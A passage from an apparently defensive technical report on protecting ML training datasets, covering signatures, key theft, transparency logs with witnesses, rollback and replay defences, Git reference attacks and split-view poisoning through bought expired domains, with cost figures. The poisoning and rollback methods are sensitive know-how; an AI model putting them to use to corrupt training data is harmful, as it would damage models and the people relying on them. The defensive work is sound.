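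Progress since then seems slow. OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group* (2026), a summary from January, describes the specification as a way to sign models. In February, HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, still listed dataset integrity on its website as a planned near-term addition. As of May 2026, the newest release of the signing program was still the one from October 2025. In an Internet-Draft from March 2026, Sharif objects that Sigstore does not cover the provenance of training data and proposes a separate attestation based on a Merkle tree over the training corpus. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so the proposal has no official standing.

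A lab can still sign a dataset today, because the signing program hashes the files in a folder whether they contain weights or photographs. But there is no agreed way to describe a dataset's records, labels and splits, and hubs don't check dataset signatures.

Some uploaders to Hugging Face, the hub that hosts most openly shared training data, already sign their datasets voluntarily. The *priorart package index*, a searchable index of software packages, comes with a signed manifest, and the program that uses the index checks the signature against one exact GitHub Actions identity before reading any data. Attestrum's *wikitext-103-sealed*, a copy of a well-known collection of Wikipedia articles, is tagged as having a Sigstore signature. In both cases, visitors have to run the check themselves.

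The hub's own signing feature is older and narrower. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how users can sign each change to a repository with GPG, a long-established encryption program, so that the website marks the change as verified. But in *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated thread on the hub's forum, a user reports that his own computer gave a different result from the website because he couldn't get some of the signers' public keys. A staff member replied that the hub had no feature for publishing them. Anyone without those keys has to rely on the hub's check. Git also identifies files and changes by SHA-1 digests by default, so these signatures share the weakness described in the previous section.

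### Who should sign, and with what algorithm

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners recommends that the owner of a dataset sign the original version and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. If one curator corrects 900 labels and another adds the night photographs, each signs a manifest that includes the digest of the version they started from. An investigator can then trace a bad label to one person's revision, which would be impossible if everyone used a single lab key. However, outsiders checking these signatures would have to know which curators work at the lab. It is therefore sensible for curators to sign revisions internally and for the lab to sign the finished release.

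The NSA also wants whoever acquires a dataset to sign it on arrival. The company then has a signature that doesn't depend on the lab, and can use it to check for changes made on its own servers.

For all these signatures, the guidance recommends algorithms that can withstand a quantum computer. Most current signatures use elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. Hash functions are much less affected, so the manifest and the Merkle tree can stay as they are. The guidance cites two standards that NIST published in 2024:

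| Standard | Algorithm | Security rests on | Smallest signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 204 | ML-DSA | Hard problems about lattices | 2,420 bytes |
| FIPS 205 | SLH-DSA | The hash function alone | 7,856 bytes |

A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes. If the lab signed each of its 400,000 photographs, the signatures would fill 968 megabytes with ML-DSA, compared with 26 megabytes with elliptic curves. With one signature per release, the difference doesn't matter. SLH-DSA is therefore attractive for datasets despite its large signatures, because the seal already relies on a hash function and SLH-DSA would add no new mathematical assumption.

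Switching algorithms is less urgent for signatures than for encryption. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it in twenty years, whereas a forged signature is useful only if it fools someone checking it at the time. But popular datasets stay in use for years, and a future attacker could sign a doctored release and date it 2026. The lab can guard against this by re-signing its old releases with a new algorithm before the old one fails.

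Tools lag behind this guidance. The documentation for Sigstore's program shows how to sign with one's own key only for elliptic curves, and Sharif's draft also proposes an elliptic curve. For now, a lab that wants to follow NSA can sign the same manifest again with a different program.

### Stolen keys and several signers

Anyone who steals the lab's private key can sign whatever they like, and the company's checks will pass. The lab can make theft harder by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs on request without releasing it. An intruder on the connected computer can still have the device sign a false manifest, but only until the lab removes them.

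Signing protects a release only from tampering that happens after it is signed. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends short-lived certificates and gives the SolarWinds attack as an example of the danger of leaked signing keys, but the example doesn't quite fit. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software before the company signed it, so they didn't need a key, and short-lived certificates would not have stopped them.

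After a theft, the lab revokes the key by announcing that nobody should trust it any more. This also puts the lab's earlier releases in doubt, because the signer chooses the date on an ordinary signature. The thief can backdate a forged release, so the company can't use the dates to tell it from a genuine one. An independent time-stamp or log entry dated before the theft shows that a release was signed before the key was stolen.

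GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024) announces a permanent record of each successful signature check, so a change to a repository stays "verified" even after its author replaces or removes the key. This is convenient when a key is merely old, but if a thief used the key before anyone noticed the theft, the thief's changes would presumably stay verified too.

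*One Signature Certificates* (Santesson and Housley, 2026) proposes creating a new key for each signature and destroying it immediately afterwards. The certificate never expires and nobody revokes it, because there is no key left to steal. But if an attacker tricks the authority into issuing them such a certificate, revocation won't help, and the lab will have to warn people about that release.

Requiring several signers reduces the damage from any single theft. The lab could give keys to three people and tell the company to accept a release only if at least two of them have signed it. Suppose each key has a 5 per cent chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least two is

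3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7 per cent. The figure is meaningless if all three keys are on the same server. Each signer should also compute the digests from their own copy of the data, because two people who both approve whatever the build server sends them provide no more protection than one. The OMS program doesn't need any changes for this. Each person can write a separate signature file, and the company's script can count how many of the expected people have signed.

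### Credentials inside public datasets

An attacker who wants to change a dataset may find a working password in someone else's dataset. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, describes how the company Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face. The search covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

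Most of them gave access to databases, cloud storage and other services, but 237 were Hugging Face tokens with write permission and 70 gave administrator rights over an organisation's account. Ayrey does not say whether any of them could change a dataset. Some probably could, since an ordinary write token on Hugging Face works for every repository its owner can edit, including datasets.

A signature made with the lab's own key would expose such a change, because the token doesn't include the key, but a signature that the hub adds during upload would not. GitHub tokens also endanger automated signing. Truffle found 130 that allow their holder to rewrite the scripts in GitHub Actions. If one of them belonged to a member of the lab, an attacker could edit the release script and let GitHub run it, and the doctored release would carry the identity that the company expects. Requiring a second person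 to approve every change to that script would prevent this attack.

If a credential leaks into a dataset, its owner has to cancel it, because deleting it from the dataset is not enough. Someone once pasted an Amazon cloud key into a chatbot, the conversation ended up in a public collection of chats, and Truffle found about 18 copies of it.

### A public log of releases

Even perfect key management doesn't stop equivocation, because a dishonest lab signs both versions of release 3 itself. The company and the safety auditor could detect this by comparing digests, but they may not know about each other.

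Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues specify, addresses a similar problem in website security. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, where a website's owner can look for any that someone else obtained in the site's name. Log operators may add entries but never change or remove them.

A log of dataset releases works the same way. Each entry contains the dataset's name, version, seal and signature. The operator builds a Merkle tree over the entries and, after each addition, signs the new root together with the number of entries. The company accepts a release only if it comes with an inclusion proof for its entry. The dishonest lab now has to log both versions of release 3, and anyone who reads the log can see them.

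An inclusion proof shows that a log entry exists, but not that it is the only entry for that release. The auditor, or a monitoring service that works for many customers, therefore has to check every new entry for duplicates.

### A consistency proof

The lab might also persuade the operator to remove an awkward entry. To rule this out, the company saves the latest root it has seen. On its next visit, it asks for a consistency proof, which shows that the new log contains every entry in the old one, in the same order.

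Suppose the log had six entries, e0 to e5, on the company's last visit and has eight now. L4 is the digest of e4, P4–5 is the parent of L4 and L5, and so on.

```
    old root (6 entries)            new root (8 entries)
       /           \                   /           \
    P0–3           P4–5             P0–3           P4–7
   /    \         /    \           /    \         /    \
 P0–1  P2–3      L4    L5        P0–1  P2–3     P4–5  P6–7
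```

The operator sends three digests: P0–3, P4–5 and P6–7. The company first computes

old root = H(0x01 ‖ P0–3 ‖ P4–5)

and checks that the result equals the root it saved. It then computes

P4–7 = H(0x01 ‖ P4–5 ‖ P6–7)

new root = H(0x01 ‖ P0–3 ‖ P4–7)

and checks the result against the root that the operator has just signed. Both computations use the same P0–3 and P4–5, which together commit to all six old entries.

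Suppose the operator has replaced e5, so that L5 and P4–5 are different in the new log. The original P4–5 gives the correct old root but the wrong new one, and the altered P4–5 does the reverse, so he cannot send a single value that satisfies both equations unless he can find a collision in the hash function.

For a log of 2³⁰ entries, the proof has at most 31 digests, or 992 bytes, and the company does not have to download the log.

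### Why a log needs witnesses

A consistency proof compares a new root with one that the same person saved earlier, so it can't reveal that other people have received different roots. Suppose the operator is working with the dishonest lab and keeps two logs that are identical through e5. In the first, e6 is the company's version of release 3, and in the second it is the auditor's. If the operator always answers the company from the first log and the auditor from the second, all inclusion and consistency proofs will succeed for both.

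Public logging makes such split views detectable, but only if people in different places compare what they have received. Google overstates the protection in its announcement of the signing program, saying that logging makes split views impossible, so that every user gets exactly the same model.

A witness is an independent organisation that checks the log on everyone's behalf and keeps a record of the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof succeeds. The witness doesn't have to store the log or understand its entries, so checking takes little storage or computation. The company accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

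If there are n witnesses and the company and the auditor each require k signatures, an operator who shows them conflicting roots needs 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both roots. With five witnesses and three required signatures, the operator has to corrupt at least one witness. With four required signatures, he has to corrupt at least three, but then two offline witnesses can hold up a new release. If only two signatures are required, he doesn't need to corrupt any, because he can show one log to two witnesses and the other log to two others.

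Two conflicting roots signed by the operator also prove misconduct, and anyone can check that proof. However, a witness can't judge the quality of the data behind an entry, and it won't flag a lab that openly logs two versions of release 3. Monitors still have to check for that.

The documentation for Sigstore's program describes how to check that the log entry exists and how signers can monitor the log, but it doesn't describe a check for signatures from witnesses. A company worried about equivocation should therefore at least save the roots it receives and compare them with those of other users. Users of the append-only ledger that NSA recommends so that no single entity can manipulate data unnoticed should do the same, because if one company runs the ledger and nobody outside the company holds its roots, that company can rewrite the history and sign it again.

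### Blockchain records

A public blockchain is another way to get a single shared history. Many independent computers hold copies and agree on each addition, so a publisher can't easily show different histories to different people. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) uses such a blockchain for companies that sell data in regular instalments, such as daily sensor readings for retraining models.

The data stay off the blockchain. When the seller has prepared an instalment, the blockchain records its digest and the time. For each delivery, it records the digest of the buyer's copy and a link to the previous delivery, and the buyer adds a signature. Neither side can later deny the delivery, and a counter in the signed message prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. Buyers must also register each model they train on the data. If a buyer hasn't done so within an agreed time, the program on the blockchain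 blocks the next delivery.

Oda measured the cost of a full round of four records. At the prices he assumes, a round costs about $13 on the main Ethereum network and $0.13 on a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Weekly deliveries to one customer would cost about $680 a year on the main network or $7 on a rollup. Someone who only wants to publish a seal needs just the preparation record, which costs $2.11 on the main network.

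The design assumes that nobody steals the signing keys, so a blockchain doesn't remove any of the problems with keys described above. It also can't confirm that a registered model is real. Oda acknowledges that a buyer could register meaningless digests to keep receiving data, and regards the rule as an incentive to report honestly.

Attestream has a more serious weakness against equivocation. To trace leaks, the seller gives every buyer a slightly different copy, for example by shifting map coordinates by about 55 metres. The digests therefore differ by design, so two buyers can't detect equivocation by comparing theirs. The preparation record commits the seller to one original, but the buyers never receive it and can't check their copies against it. A seller could change labels in one buyer's copy, and the records would still look normal.

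For the road-sign lab, a witnessed log is the better choice. It detects rewritten history as a blockchain would, but without transaction fees, and all customers get identical files whose digests they can compare. A blockchain is more useful when buyer and seller distrust each other and can't agree on who should run a log or act as witness. Even then, they may not need to put every record on it. Oda allows the signed receipts to stay in an audited database, with only a digest of them going on a public blockchain from time to time. A log operator could likewise put the log's root on a blockchain once a day, so that a single transaction would cover every release in the log.

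## Detecting rollback and replay

An outdated release passes every digest and signature check, and looking it up in a public log doesn't help because it has a genuine entry there. To detect that a release is outdated, the client (the program that downloads and checks the data) needs either information saved from earlier downloads or a recent signed statement of which version is current.

### LAION-5B and its replacement

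Some outdated datasets are much worse than their replacements. LAION-5B is a list of captioned links to web images that developers have used to train image generators. LAION (2023), the German nonprofit that published it, says it has more than 5.85 billion entries. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew the dataset at once.

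The cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared hashes of the links and images with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links. Many of these were probably dead by then, so LAION considers the figure an upper limit. The less strict of the two new versions also leaves out about 65 million entries that an automatic filter had rated very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords.

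Surviving copies of LAION's original dataset are genuine, so they still match a digest that a company recorded in 2022, even though they contain harmful links. LAION urged everyone still using the old version to switch to the new one. People with old copies could also compare them with the new list and delete any entries missing from it. LAION considers this safe because the comparison returns tens of millions of entries, which hide the few illegal ones. Other publishers should take the same care, since a notice listing only the bad records would help people find them.

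Replacing the dataset did not change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the clean-up but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn as well. One of them, an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, was still easy to download until the company Runway ML removed it, about eight months after his report. The old data stayed in use without any attack. A malicious mirror could bring the old data back just by serving an old copy of the dataset.

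### What each defence has to remember

Pinning means requesting a dataset by the digest of one exact version. The client stores the digest, and any other version, older or newer, fails the comparison. Of these defences, only pinning needs no help from the publisher, because the company can compute the digest itself. But the company can't use a pin to check whether the version it chose is still the right one.

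With a version counter, the publisher puts a number in the signed part of each manifest and raises it with every release. The client stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses anything lower. If the number were unsigned, a mirror could relabel release 1 as release 7.

An attacker with a stolen signing key can sign a release with a version number far above the current one, perhaps the highest that the format allows. Clients then reject every genuine release as outdated. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the publisher needs a way to reset the version counter, and the reset must require a key that the attacker doesn't have.

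In a hash chain, each manifest contains the digest of the previous one. The client stores the digest of the last manifest it accepted, and accepts a new manifest only if it can follow the digests back to the stored one. Release 2 leads back to release 1 but not to release 3, so a client that has stored release 3's digest rejects it. A chain can also expose a dishonest lab that built release 4 on a different release 3 from the one it gave the company. The version numbers would be in order, but the digests wouldn't lead back to the stored one. To check the chain, the client has to fetch every manifest between the stored one and the new one, unless a public log can give it a consistency proof instead.

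A counter or a chain can't show that a newer version exists. To let clients detect that they are out of date, the publisher signs a short statement of the current version with an expiry time, and replaces it before it expires. The client needs a correct clock for this check but no record of earlier versions.

An administrator can also roll back the client's own records. Restoring a disk image from March restores the version number that the client had stored in March. Training jobs often start in a fresh container, a disposable copy of the software environment, and have no record at all. The company can solve the problem of missing records by keeping the record on a server that every job consults. To protect that record from its own administrators, the company needs a small trusted memory that they can't rewind. Many computers have a security chip called a TPM (trusted platform module), which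 can hold a counter that only goes up.

### The package managers of 2008

Most of these ideas come from research on package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) examined ten package managers, assuming an attacker who controls a mirror or the network and has copies of old packages but no signing keys. They use "replay" for what this report calls rollback.

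All ten package managers were open to freeze attacks, which hide new updates from the client. Only one, a research system called Stork, checked that the dates on signed files never went backwards. Three others, including Debian's APT, had a date in their signed files but didn't compare it with the previous one. In *Attacks on Package Managers*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues give the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. After a security fix, the old list of files is still correctly signed, so a malicious mirror can use it to keep a client on the insecure version.

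The attacker's options depended heavily on what the publisher signed. When each package had its own signature but nothing covered the collection, the attacker could combine old versions from different dates. A single signature over a list of all the packages limited the attacker to serving the whole collection as it stood on one past date. Adding a date check and an expiry time would prevent that too. The team built this into Stork by signing the overall list as well as the package descriptions, and measured an overhead of 2 to 5 per cent.

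Getting control of a mirror was easy. The researchers rented a server for $200 a month, using a fake company called Lockdown Hosting and a fake administrator. All five Linux distributions they approached accepted it as an official mirror, and military and government computers downloaded from it. Many distributions checked automatically that their mirrors were up to date, but a dishonest operator could recognise the checking computer by its address and send current files only to that computer. Dataset mirrors could do the same, so each client has to check for itself that its files are current.

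One distribution, openSUSE, partly solved this problem by sending out the signed lists itself and leaving only the packages to the mirrors. This approach suits datasets well. The road-sign lab could serve its manifest of a few dozen megabytes from its own site while the mirrors carry the photographs. A malicious mirror then couldn't choose which version users get, although someone who controls the network still might. Debian and Ubuntu ran a separate server for security updates, but if it was unreachable, their clients carried on without it and became vulnerable again. A client that can't find out which version is current should stop and report the problem.

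Samuel and Cappos (2009) found in *Package Managers Still Vulnerable* that most major projects had begun to fix these flaws, but some of the most popular still didn't fully protect their users.

### The Update Framework

Samuel, Cappos and others went on to develop The Update Framework, which divides the work of signing among several roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own file, and every file has an expiry date. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes four required roles:

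| Role | What its signed file contains |
|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for every role, and how many of them must sign |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file that users want |
| Snapshot | The version number or digest of every targets file |
| Timestamp | The digest and size of the current snapshot file |

For the road-sign lab, the targets file would be the manifest of a release. If the lab publishes photographs and labels under separate manifests, the snapshot ties the two together. A client then checks for a new release as follows:

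1. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and that the version is no older than the last one it accepted.
2. If the timestamp names the snapshot that the client already has, there is nothing new and it stops.
3. Otherwise, it downloads the new snapshot, compares it with the digest in the timestamp and checks that no version number in it has gone down.
4. It downloads the manifests that the snapshot lists and checks them in the same way.
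5. It downloads the data and compares the files with the manifests.

The stored version numbers stop a rollback. The timestamp's short life limits how long a freeze can last, since the attacker eventually has no valid timestamp to present. The snapshot prevents a mix-and-match attack, because no genuine snapshot lists the photographs of release 2 with the labels of release 1.

The framework keeps the snapshot and timestamp in separate files, though one file could hold both. Clients download the timestamp constantly, so it needs to be small, while the snapshot grows with the number of manifests. The publisher must also re-sign the timestamp at short intervals, which usually means leaving its key on a connected server where a thief might reach it, but the snapshot key can stay offline. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can't create a fake release, but can prolong a freeze by renewing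 the timestamp for an old snapshot until that snapshot expires.

The design only helps if the client carries out the checks correctly. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* entry reports that a version of the framework written in the Go programming language had faulty rollback checks on the files of every role except root. An attacker could use the flaw to make clients install old software. A company can test for this kind of mistake by offering its own client last year's release from a test server and confirming that the client refuses it.

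### Four versions and three clients

Suppose a publisher has released four versions of a dataset of captioned photographs. Version 3 came out at 9:00 on 1 June and removed 500 records that should never have been in the dataset. Version 4 came out at 9:00 on 1 September. The publisher signs a new timestamp every hour. On 10 September, an attacker who controls a mirror serves version 2 with its genuine manifest and signature, and the last timestamp the publisher signed for it.

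Client A downloaded version 3 in July and stored its number. It refuses version 2, because 2 is less than 3.

Client B is new and checks only signatures, so it accepts version 2, and the 500 bad records go into training. The researchers noticed the same pattern in 2008, when most package managers refused to downgrade an installed package but would install an old version of a package that wasn't already installed.

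Client C is also new, but it requires a timestamp less than 24 hours old. The publisher signed the last timestamp for version 2 just before 9:00 on 1 June, more than three months earlier, so client C rejects version 2 even though it has never received version 3.

The attacker then tries version 3. Client A rejects only versions lower than 3, so it accepts this one and doesn't detect that version 4 exists. Client C rejects it because the last timestamp for version 3 is nine days old.

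| Client | Served version 2 | Served version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A: remembers version 3 | Refuses | Accepts, and misses version 4 |
| B: new, checks only signatures | Accepts the bad records | Accepts, and misses version 4 |
| C: new, requires a timestamp less than 24 hours old | Refuses | Refuses |
| Pinned to version 2 | Accepts the bad records, as requested | Refuses |

Client C could still accept an outdated version for up to a day. At 8:00 on 2 June, the last timestamp for version 2 was about 23 hours old, so the attacker could have replayed it. A limit of one hour would shorten this period, but a brief fault at the publisher would stop every download. For a dataset that changes four times a year, 24 hours seems a reasonable compromise, especially if the publisher also warns known users directly about urgent withdrawals.

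Client C also relies on its clock. If the attacker can set the clock back to 1 June, the old timestamp looks fresh again. Client A would still reject version 2, because its check doesn't involve the time. A thief with the timestamp key could also get client C to accept version 2, as long as the other signed files for that version hadn't expired, but he couldn't erase client A's record of version 3. Using both checks is therefore best.

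### Moving a branch in Git

Many dataset repositories, including those on Hugging Face, use Git, a program for tracking changes to source code. Git saves each state of a project as a commit, which contains the digest of the commit before it. Altering an old commit changes its digest, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next commit, so the history appears well protected.

The names that people use to find a commit have no such protection. A branch such as "main" is a name that normally moves forward with each new commit, and a tag such as "v3.0" is a name for one particular state. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) points out that Git keeps the reference to a branch's latest commit outside the store in which it identifies everything by digest. The reference is typically a tiny file containing the digest of one commit. Here C1 to C4 are the commits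 for the four versions of the photograph dataset:

```
C1 <--- C2 <--- C3 <--- C4
         ^               ^
         |               |
   "main" after      "main" as the
    the attack       publisher left it
```

The attacker only has to replace the digest of C4 in that file with the digest of C2. He doesn't need to forge a commit or have a signing key. If the publisher signed all four commits, the signature on C2 is still valid.

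Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues (2016), in *On omitting commits and committing omissions*, tested such attacks on a standard Git server and on popular hosting services, including GitHub and GitLab. An intruder on the server can edit the reference file directly, and an attacker on the network can briefly redirect a victim to a fake repository. A malicious developer can change the reference in their own copy and let Git pass the change on. In one demonstration, an attacker between GitHub and a developer's computer replaced one reference with another, so that the developer installed a vulnerable version of Django, a library for building websites. Another attack moves the main branch to an experimental commit that has not been fully tested. For a dataset, that could be a batch of labels still waiting for review.

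Tags are no safer, although people tend to treat them as permanent. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026), a study of altered tags, explains that Git lets a maintainer point an existing tag at a different commit, which becomes a security problem when users rely on the tag's name alone. Linus Torvalds, who created Git, argued in 2007 that silently overwriting a tag people had already fetched would be a serious security problem, and that maintainers who insist on moving a published tag should announce it.

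An attacker can present an old signed reference as easily as an old commit, so signing the references isn't enough. Torres-Arias and colleagues have developers keep a shared, signed log of what they do to the repository. Anyone who fetches a branch can compare it with the log and detect whether the branch has moved without a matching entry. The log works with existing hosting services and needs no new software on the server.

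A later project, gittuf, builds on this idea and on The Update Framework. It stores the log inside the repository and adds signed rules about who may change which branches, tags and files. If the road-sign lab allowed only two curators to move the main branch, a client running gittuf would reject a move by anyone else, even someone with full access to the server.

Both designs suit the people who maintain a dataset better than the people who download it. Torres-Arias and colleagues assume that developers talk to each other by email and other channels, and would soon notice if some of them had stopped receiving changes. The users of a public dataset mostly don't know each other. If a server shows one of them an old branch and an equally old copy of the log, the branch and the log will match. Forbidding developers to rewrite history doesn't help when the attacker controls the disk. *It's a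 Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), which proposes a system for controlled rollback of cloud applications, argues that Git can't prevent rollback on untrusted storage without protected hardware and counters that never go down.

A returning client can still protect itself cheaply. It stores the digest of the last commit it used and asks Git whether the new commit descends from it. C4 descends from C3 and C2 doesn't, so a client that has stored C3 can detect the attack. (It will also raise an alarm if the publisher has rewritten the history for an innocent reason, which deserves a question anyway.)

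### Pinning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's software for loading datasets has a setting called `revision`, which accepts the name of a branch, a tag or the digest of a commit. With a made-up dataset name, the three choices look like this:

```
load_dataset("road-lab/signs", revision="main")
load_dataset("road-lab/signs", revision="v3.0")
load_dataset("road-lab/signs", revision="<40-digit commit digest>")
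```

The first line loads whatever the main branch points to at that moment, which is also the default. The second loads whatever the tag points to. Only the third pins the version, because the owner can't move a commit digest to different contents. The company should record the digest in the training configuration and with the finished model, so a later investigator knows which version to fetch.

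The setting only selects which version the hub sends, so the company still has to check the files it receives. It should compare them with a manifest whose digest it obtained separately. That manifest should use SHA-256, because Git's own digests use SHA-1 by default.

A pinned job doesn't load doctored files uploaded by someone who takes over the publisher's account, but it also misses corrections, such as the removal of 500 bad records. Deleting the old version from the hub may not help, because the loading software keeps downloaded files on the user's disk and can reuse them. A team that pinned the original LAION-5B list and saved a copy could have kept training with it after December 2023 without seeing an error.

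The company should therefore separate choosing a version from checking whether that version is still acceptable. The training job loads only the pinned version. A second program fetches the publisher's signed statement of the current version every day. If the pinned version is no longer current, the program alerts someone, who reads the reasons for the change and decides whether to change the pinned version. If the publisher has marked the pinned version as withdrawn, the company should start no new jobs until that person has decided. Deliberately returning to an older version is sometimes right, but the company should record who approved it.

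### Sequence numbers and nonces

Some models keep training on new data after their first training run. The road-sign company, for example, updates its recogniser with the lab's signed Monday batches. A replayed batch may be only a week old, so a generous age limit won't stop it.

The usual defence is a sequence number. The lab numbers the batches in order and includes each batch's number and the dataset's name in the signed part. The company stores the number of the last batch it accepted. If that was batch 41, it refuses another batch 41 or anything earlier. If batch 43 arrives next, the company can tell that batch 42 is missing. The dataset's name matters because the lab may sign several datasets with the same key. Without the name, batch 42 of the traffic-light photographs could pass for batch 42 of the road signs.

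Networks sometimes deliver batches out of order, so a strict ordering rule may reject good data. The company can accept batch 43 provisionally and keep it out of training until batch 42 arrives. It also needs a deadline, because it can't tell from sequence numbers that the newest batch is missing until a later one arrives. If nothing has arrived by Tuesday, someone should contact the lab.

A nonce is a number used only once. The company sends the lab a long random number and asks which batch is the latest. The lab signs its answer together with the number. An attacker can't reuse an earlier answer because it contains a different nonce. This works even for a client with no history or reliable clock, so it would also have protected client B from version 2 of the photograph dataset. But the lab has to sign a separate answer for every question, using a key on a computer connected to the network.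 Timestamps therefore scale better for a popular public dataset, but nonces are suitable for a supplier with a few customers.

The lab could also chain the batches by including the previous batch's digest in each one. The company then stores one digest and can detect a repeated, missing or reordered batch. It can also detect a batch 42 that follows a different batch 41 from the one it received.

### The hash chain in MammothDP

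An administrator who can restore an old copy of the training system can also restore the old copies of these numbers and digests. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann et al., 2026) addresses this problem for models trained on sensitive records such as medical data.

MammothDP trains a boosted decision tree model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the server's operator can't look into or alter. The program adds random noise during training so that outsiders can't tell from the model whether a particular person's record was in the data. Each use of the data still reveals a little, so the program deducts each use from a fixed privacy budget and stops when nothing is left.

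When the program shuts down, it encrypts its state, including the model and the remaining budget, and saves it on the server's disk. The operator can't read or change this file but can keep old copies. If he gives the program a copy from before the last computation, the program resumes with the earlier budget and spends it again. Without protection, he can repeat this as often as he likes, with new noise each time, and average the results. Averaging 100 results reduces the noise to a tenth of that in a single result. This gives him private information about the people in the data, but it doesn't let him insert or alter training records.

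To prevent this, MammothDP keeps a single digest that stands for all the data received so far. When batch n arrives, the program computes

history(n) = H(history(n−1) ‖ batch n)

starting from zero. It stores this value in the encrypted state and also in a trusted memory that the operator can't rewind, for which the researchers used a TPM. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The program receives the new batch and opens its saved state.
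2. It compares the chain value in the state with the one in the trusted memory and stops if they differ.
3. It saves an encrypted copy of the batch, computes the new chain value and writes that value to the trusted memory.
4. It trains on the batch and deducts the cost from the privacy budget.
5. It saves the new model, budget and chain value as its new state.

Suppose the program has trained through batch 8, and the operator then restores the state saved after batch 5. That state contains history(5), but the trusted memory contains history(8), so the program stops at step 2.

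The program has to update the trusted memory before training begins. An earlier system, ElephantDP, updated its counter after the computation. The operator could therefore start a computation, measure how long its steps took, shut the program down before it saved anything, and repeat this as many times as he wanted, collecting timings that reveal private information.

This order causes a problem if the computer crashes during step 4. The trusted memory already contains history(8), but the newest saved state still contains history(7), which looks just like a rollback. A recovery routine computes H(history(7) ‖ batch 8) from that state and the saved copy of batch 8, then compares the result with the trusted memory. Any other batch would give a different value, so the routine trains on the batch again only if the two match. The repeated run uses the same random noise as the interrupted one,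 so the operator has nothing new to average.

A password known only to the program protects the value in the TPM. The operator can set a new password and overwrite the value, but then the program can no longer read it and stops, so he can halt the training but not rewind it. The TPM also signs its messages together with a nonce, which keeps him from replaying an old reading. Kirschte and colleagues argue informally that these measures protect the budget if the protected part of the computer works as intended and at least one of the organisations supplying data is honest.

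The hash chain alone doesn't stop anyone from replaying a batch. If batch 8 arrives a second time as new input, MammothDP adds it to the chain as batch 9 and trains on it. The road-sign company would still need the lab's sequence numbers, and it should keep the last accepted number in the protected state. Otherwise, an administrator could restore the model and the counter from four weeks ago, and the last four Monday batches would look new again.

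## Datasets published as lists of web links

Some image datasets are published as a table of web links and captions, without the images themselves. Each user runs a program that downloads the pictures from the links. If the road-sign lab published its dataset this way, the company could check the table's signature, log entry and timestamp and still train on pictures that nobody at the lab has seen.

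### Why publishers release only links

Distributing copies of the images is often too expensive or legally risky. The pictures in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and a publisher who gathers images from millions of websites rarely has permission to redistribute them. *Theia* (2026), a project that captions the disaster photographs in Incidents1M, cites copyright and bandwidth as the reasons that collection comes as a file of links. Many of the pictures also show private individuals.

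One of the largest such lists is DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023 with 12.8 billion entries. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) explains that CommonPool's curators downloaded the images to filter them but released only a table and a download script. Every user therefore has to download the images again from the original websites, months or years after the curators did.

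A seal over the table covers only the links and captions. If a website's owner puts a different picture at the same address, the table doesn't change, so every check on it still succeeds. Pinning the table doesn't help, because the pinned version contains the same links.

### Buying expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes split-view poisoning, an attack in which the dataset's publisher and its user see different content at the same address. The attacker doesn't have to break into a website. Website owners lease their domain names, and when one of them stops paying, anyone else can take over the lease and serve any file at the old addresses. Encrypted connections don't prevent this, since the new leaseholder can get a valid certificate for the domain, as the researchers did for the domains they bought.

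The attacker can't edit the captions or add links, but he can read the list and pick out the domains worth buying. To find out how many were available, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no such name. They then checked which of the expired names were for sale, leaving out those held by resellers. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

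| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
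| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older lists generally had more expired domains, but even 0.01 per cent of LAION-2B-en is about 230,000 pictures. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset for $60 a year or less.

New lists are vulnerable too. The researchers tested COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that an attacker with $1,000 could already have controlled 0.1 per cent of its images. The publisher had taken nearly a year to collect the images, and some of the earliest domains had since lapsed.

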